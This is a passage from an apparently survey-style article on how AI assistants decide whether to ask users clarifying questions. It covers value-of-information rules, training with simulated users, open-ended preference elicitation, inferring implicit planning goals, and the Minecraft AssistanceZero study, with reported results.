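Without asking, the assistant should write an acceptance, which users approve with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If it asks about work and the user says "no", an acceptance has a 0.9 chance of approval. If the user says "yes", they are equally likely to want to accept or negotiate, and either draft has a 0.6 chance. The average is still 0.75, so asking about work doesn't improve the chance of approval. Asking about terms always identifies the right draft and raises the chance to 0.9, a gain of 0.15.

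Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, choose questions by this second measure. Let b be the probabilities of the possible goals and U(θ, a) the value of action a to a user with goal θ. The best the assistant can expect without asking is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over the goals. For each question, the assistant predicts the possible answers, updates b for each one and averages the resulting values of V. The value of the question is this average minus V(b). The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

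A language model supplies all the probabilities. Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases from real consultations, choosing flights and shopping from incomplete requests. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold, and tuned both alternatives for each task and each penalty for asking a question. Their rule needed no tuning, and they report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

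A separate comparison covered a wider range of costs. It combined the animals, where a correct answer earned 1, with the diagnoses, where it earned 10. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's reward after subtracting the cost of its questions:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
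| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

When questions carried the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask none, but the rule still asked some and did worse as a result. The model may have overestimated how informative the answers would be, since its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

An assistant following the rule can also ask too little, because it plans only one question ahead. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess is right 1% of the time. After any yes-or-no question that rules some out, the next guess is right 2% of the time on average, however evenly the question divides them. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and each question subtracts 0.05, the first question adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, so the assistant won't ask it. Yet seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal and subtract only 0.35 in total. Choosing questions that divide the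 animals evenly works better here because every animal requires a different guess and one answer is seldom enough.

### Training a model to ask

Raters usually see only the assistant's next reply when they give preferences, which discourages questions. Suppose a rater with one of the two original goals asks for a draft. A guess has a 0.6 chance of approval, while a question contains no draft, so the rater may well prefer the guess. If the rater could answer the question and see the resulting draft, the chance of approval would be 0.9, and asking would be better than guessing.

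In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggested that this is why models of the time rarely asked, and they simulated the missing turns. They used real search queries that annotators had answered in different acceptable ways, perhaps because "football" can mean more than one sport. Each answer stood for a user who expected it. When a model proposed a question, a second model replied as each user would, and a third then answered the original query. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. Direct answers were scored the same way and won ties, so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly.

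They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these labels and used the F1 score, from 0 to 100, to measure how well the final answers matched the ones users expected. The models scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9. Versions trained with a standard reward model, which judged each question without seeing what followed, scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5. Models that always answered directly scored at most 25.

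Some of the gain from asking had nothing to do with ambiguity. Asking raised one model's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on queries with only one right answer, probably because the simulated user's reply contained a useful clue. Zhang and colleagues had removed replies that stated the answer outright, but the remaining replies could still narrow it down.

The same model learned less about when to ask. When it could either ask or answer, its choices matched annotators' judgments of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be right, at 61.9% against 55.4%.

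These are early results from small models. Later methods, listed in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), reward an assistant for the outcome of several turns or for the information it gains on each turn. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users who withhold varying amounts of detail and allow only limited interaction. It then tests the assistants with users and measures both the burden on those users and the quality of the result.

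### Open-ended questions to real people

An assistant will find it hard to prepare a list of possible answers when users have trouble describing what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of someone who enjoys articles about tennis. This person may follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and the few articles they have liked may not show which.

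Their method, GATE, is the one that worked from the transcript in the comparison with CLIPR's written rules. In the original experiments, 388 people each spent five minutes explaining their preferences. Some wrote a description, some labelled existing examples, and others answered GPT-4's open-ended or yes-or-no questions or judged examples it made up. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would answer new questions in one of three areas: which articles they would like, when stealing bread is acceptable, and which email addresses are valid.

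Li and colleagues measured how much and how quickly each method improved these predictions. Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the moral questions. They also did better than labelled examples for articles, the only subject where the researchers tested existing examples. Participants generally found GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a description. The evidence is weakest for email addresses, where only the made-up examples improved significantly on predictions made with no information about the person. Each method had 20 to 30 participants per subject.

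GPT-4's questions did not seem to push people's preferences in one direction. For each test question, about the same share of people answered "yes" whether they had written a description or talked to GPT-4. This comparison would not detect shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

### Models that did not ask

GPT-4 asked questions in these experiments because the researchers instructed it to. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) tested whether newer models would ask without being told to. The paper describes a banking chatbot whose user asks it to pay the rent. The user assumes, without saying so, that the chatbot will pay by credit card at the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

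The experiments reproduced this problem in 500 planning tasks. In each task, the simulated user had several goals but stated only some of them, and its plan was based on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. A model received the stated goals, the plan, and descriptions of the real situation and the one the user imagined. It had to name all the user's goals and no others.

None of the four models asked a question. The instructions told them to name the goals, though, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave in an ordinary conversation. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told three of the models to ask questions and had a version of DeepSeek-R1 answer as the user. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the two better models named exactly the right goals:

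| Task | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, with questions | Qwen3.5, no questions | Qwen3.5, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Serving snacks | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Delivering packages | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Directing rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Directing satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Questions clearly helped with the blocks but made Qwen worse at most other tasks. After the exchange, both models more often added goals that the user did not have. Gemma did so in 33% of its answers, up from 17%, and Qwen in 36%, up from 11%.

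Part of the problem was the simulated user's answers, which were sometimes wrong or repeated the model's own questions. Other answers listed all the goals, leaving the model nothing to infer. The experiment therefore does not show how much the models would gain from competent answers. But a model also has to use the answers well, and the latent preference benchmark included cases where assistants discovered a preference and then neglected it. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise identifies answering after the clarification as the main bottleneck in its question-answering tests.

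### Finding steps the user took for granted

In planning tasks, an assistant can sometimes guarantee that it will meet an unstated requirement. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues assume that people don't mention what they think is bound to happen. A tourist who asks for a route to the art museum may also want to see the city centre, but not say so because they believe every route goes through it. The assistant knows about the metro and plans a route that bypasses the centre.

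A place or event is a *bottleneck* if every way of reaching the goal passes through it. The assistant considers all the beliefs the user might have about the city and finds the bottlenecks under each. These are the steps the user might want but would not think to mention. If one plan can include all of them, it works as a shared response, and the assistant follows it without asking. Otherwise the assistant asks about individual bottlenecks, starting with any it cannot reach. It stops asking when a single plan covers everything the user might still want, or when the user confirms a combination of steps that no plan can include.

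Tulli and colleagues prove that this strategy needs the fewest questions on average. In simulated mazes with 64 squares, it took 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms, both approaches took 3.2, so the saving depends on the environment.

They also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single targeted question. Most (68.5%) chose the second. This is modest support, since the first robot asked 22 questions in one of the two scenarios, and nobody saw a robot that asked nothing.

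The guarantee holds only if the user's real beliefs are among those the assistant considers and the user answers correctly. It also covers only steps that the user thought unavoidable, so it doesn't cover a tourist who knows about the metro but forgot to mention the city centre.

### Acting before the goal is clear

Instead of asking or waiting, an assistant that is unsure of the user's goal can sometimes start on the parts of the task that are the same whatever the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being shown the design. This assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Digging the foundation requires little knowledge of the design, but adding the final decorations requires a lot.

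Standard reinforcement learning produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and earned a penalty, so it learned not to place any. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible actions. This lets the assistant help with the parts it is sure about and leave the rest to the person.

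With simulated users, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the user's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the standard method built 7%. People who played with AssistanceZero rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player removed one or two misplaced ones.

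The Minecraft assistant cannot ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for language models in which every message counts as an action, a simulated user has a hidden task, and another model judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. This training would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, because the answers could help it complete the task. They have not tested this, and its success would depend on how realistically the simulated user answered. Even in Minecraft, the choice of simulated user affected how well the trained assistant worked with others.

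### What questions cost and what answers leave open

The calculations above need a number for how much a question burdens the user, and nobody knows how to measure that well. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they describe as a simplification. A fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first. Some questions also intrude on the user's privacy, as when a contract assistant asks why someone wants to leave their job. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive information as possible and letting users decline to answer. The GATE experiments suggest that answering questions need not be harder than writing a full description, but the participants were paid to explain their preferences, and someone who wants a quick letter may be less patient.

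People may also not know the answer. Suppose one user in five names the wrong goal when asked about the contract. The assistant can then be only 80% sure of the goal, and the chance of approval for each later draft rises from 0.6 to 0.78 instead of 0.9. The assistant would learn at least as much from the user's reaction to the signing reply. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat mistakes and "I don't know" as random noise and leave them out of their calculations. In the robot study by Tulli and colleagues, participants gave the answers needed to do the task in the best way only 68% of the time, although the method assumes that every answer is right. Showing users two short drafts may work better than asking them to describe their goal, because people can often recognise what they want before they can explain it. If the user has no settled goal, the drafts may help create one, as the previous section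 described.

An honest answer can also fit several goals. A user who is asked what they hope to achieve may say "I want this settled by Friday". If that answer is equally likely under goals A and B, the assistant has used up a question and the probabilities are still one half each. "Do you want to sign as it stands or ask for changes?" would distinguish the two goals, but it leaves out a user who has already signed and wants to get out. Adding "or something else?" takes only a few words and lets the user name a goal the assistant had not considered.

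Asking may even make mistakes harder to notice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) finds that after clarifying questions, users can feel better understood and become more willing to accept an answer that still has problems. Their approval of a draft is then weaker evidence that the assistant has the right goal, and an assistant that doesn't allow for this will become too confident in what it inferred from their replies.
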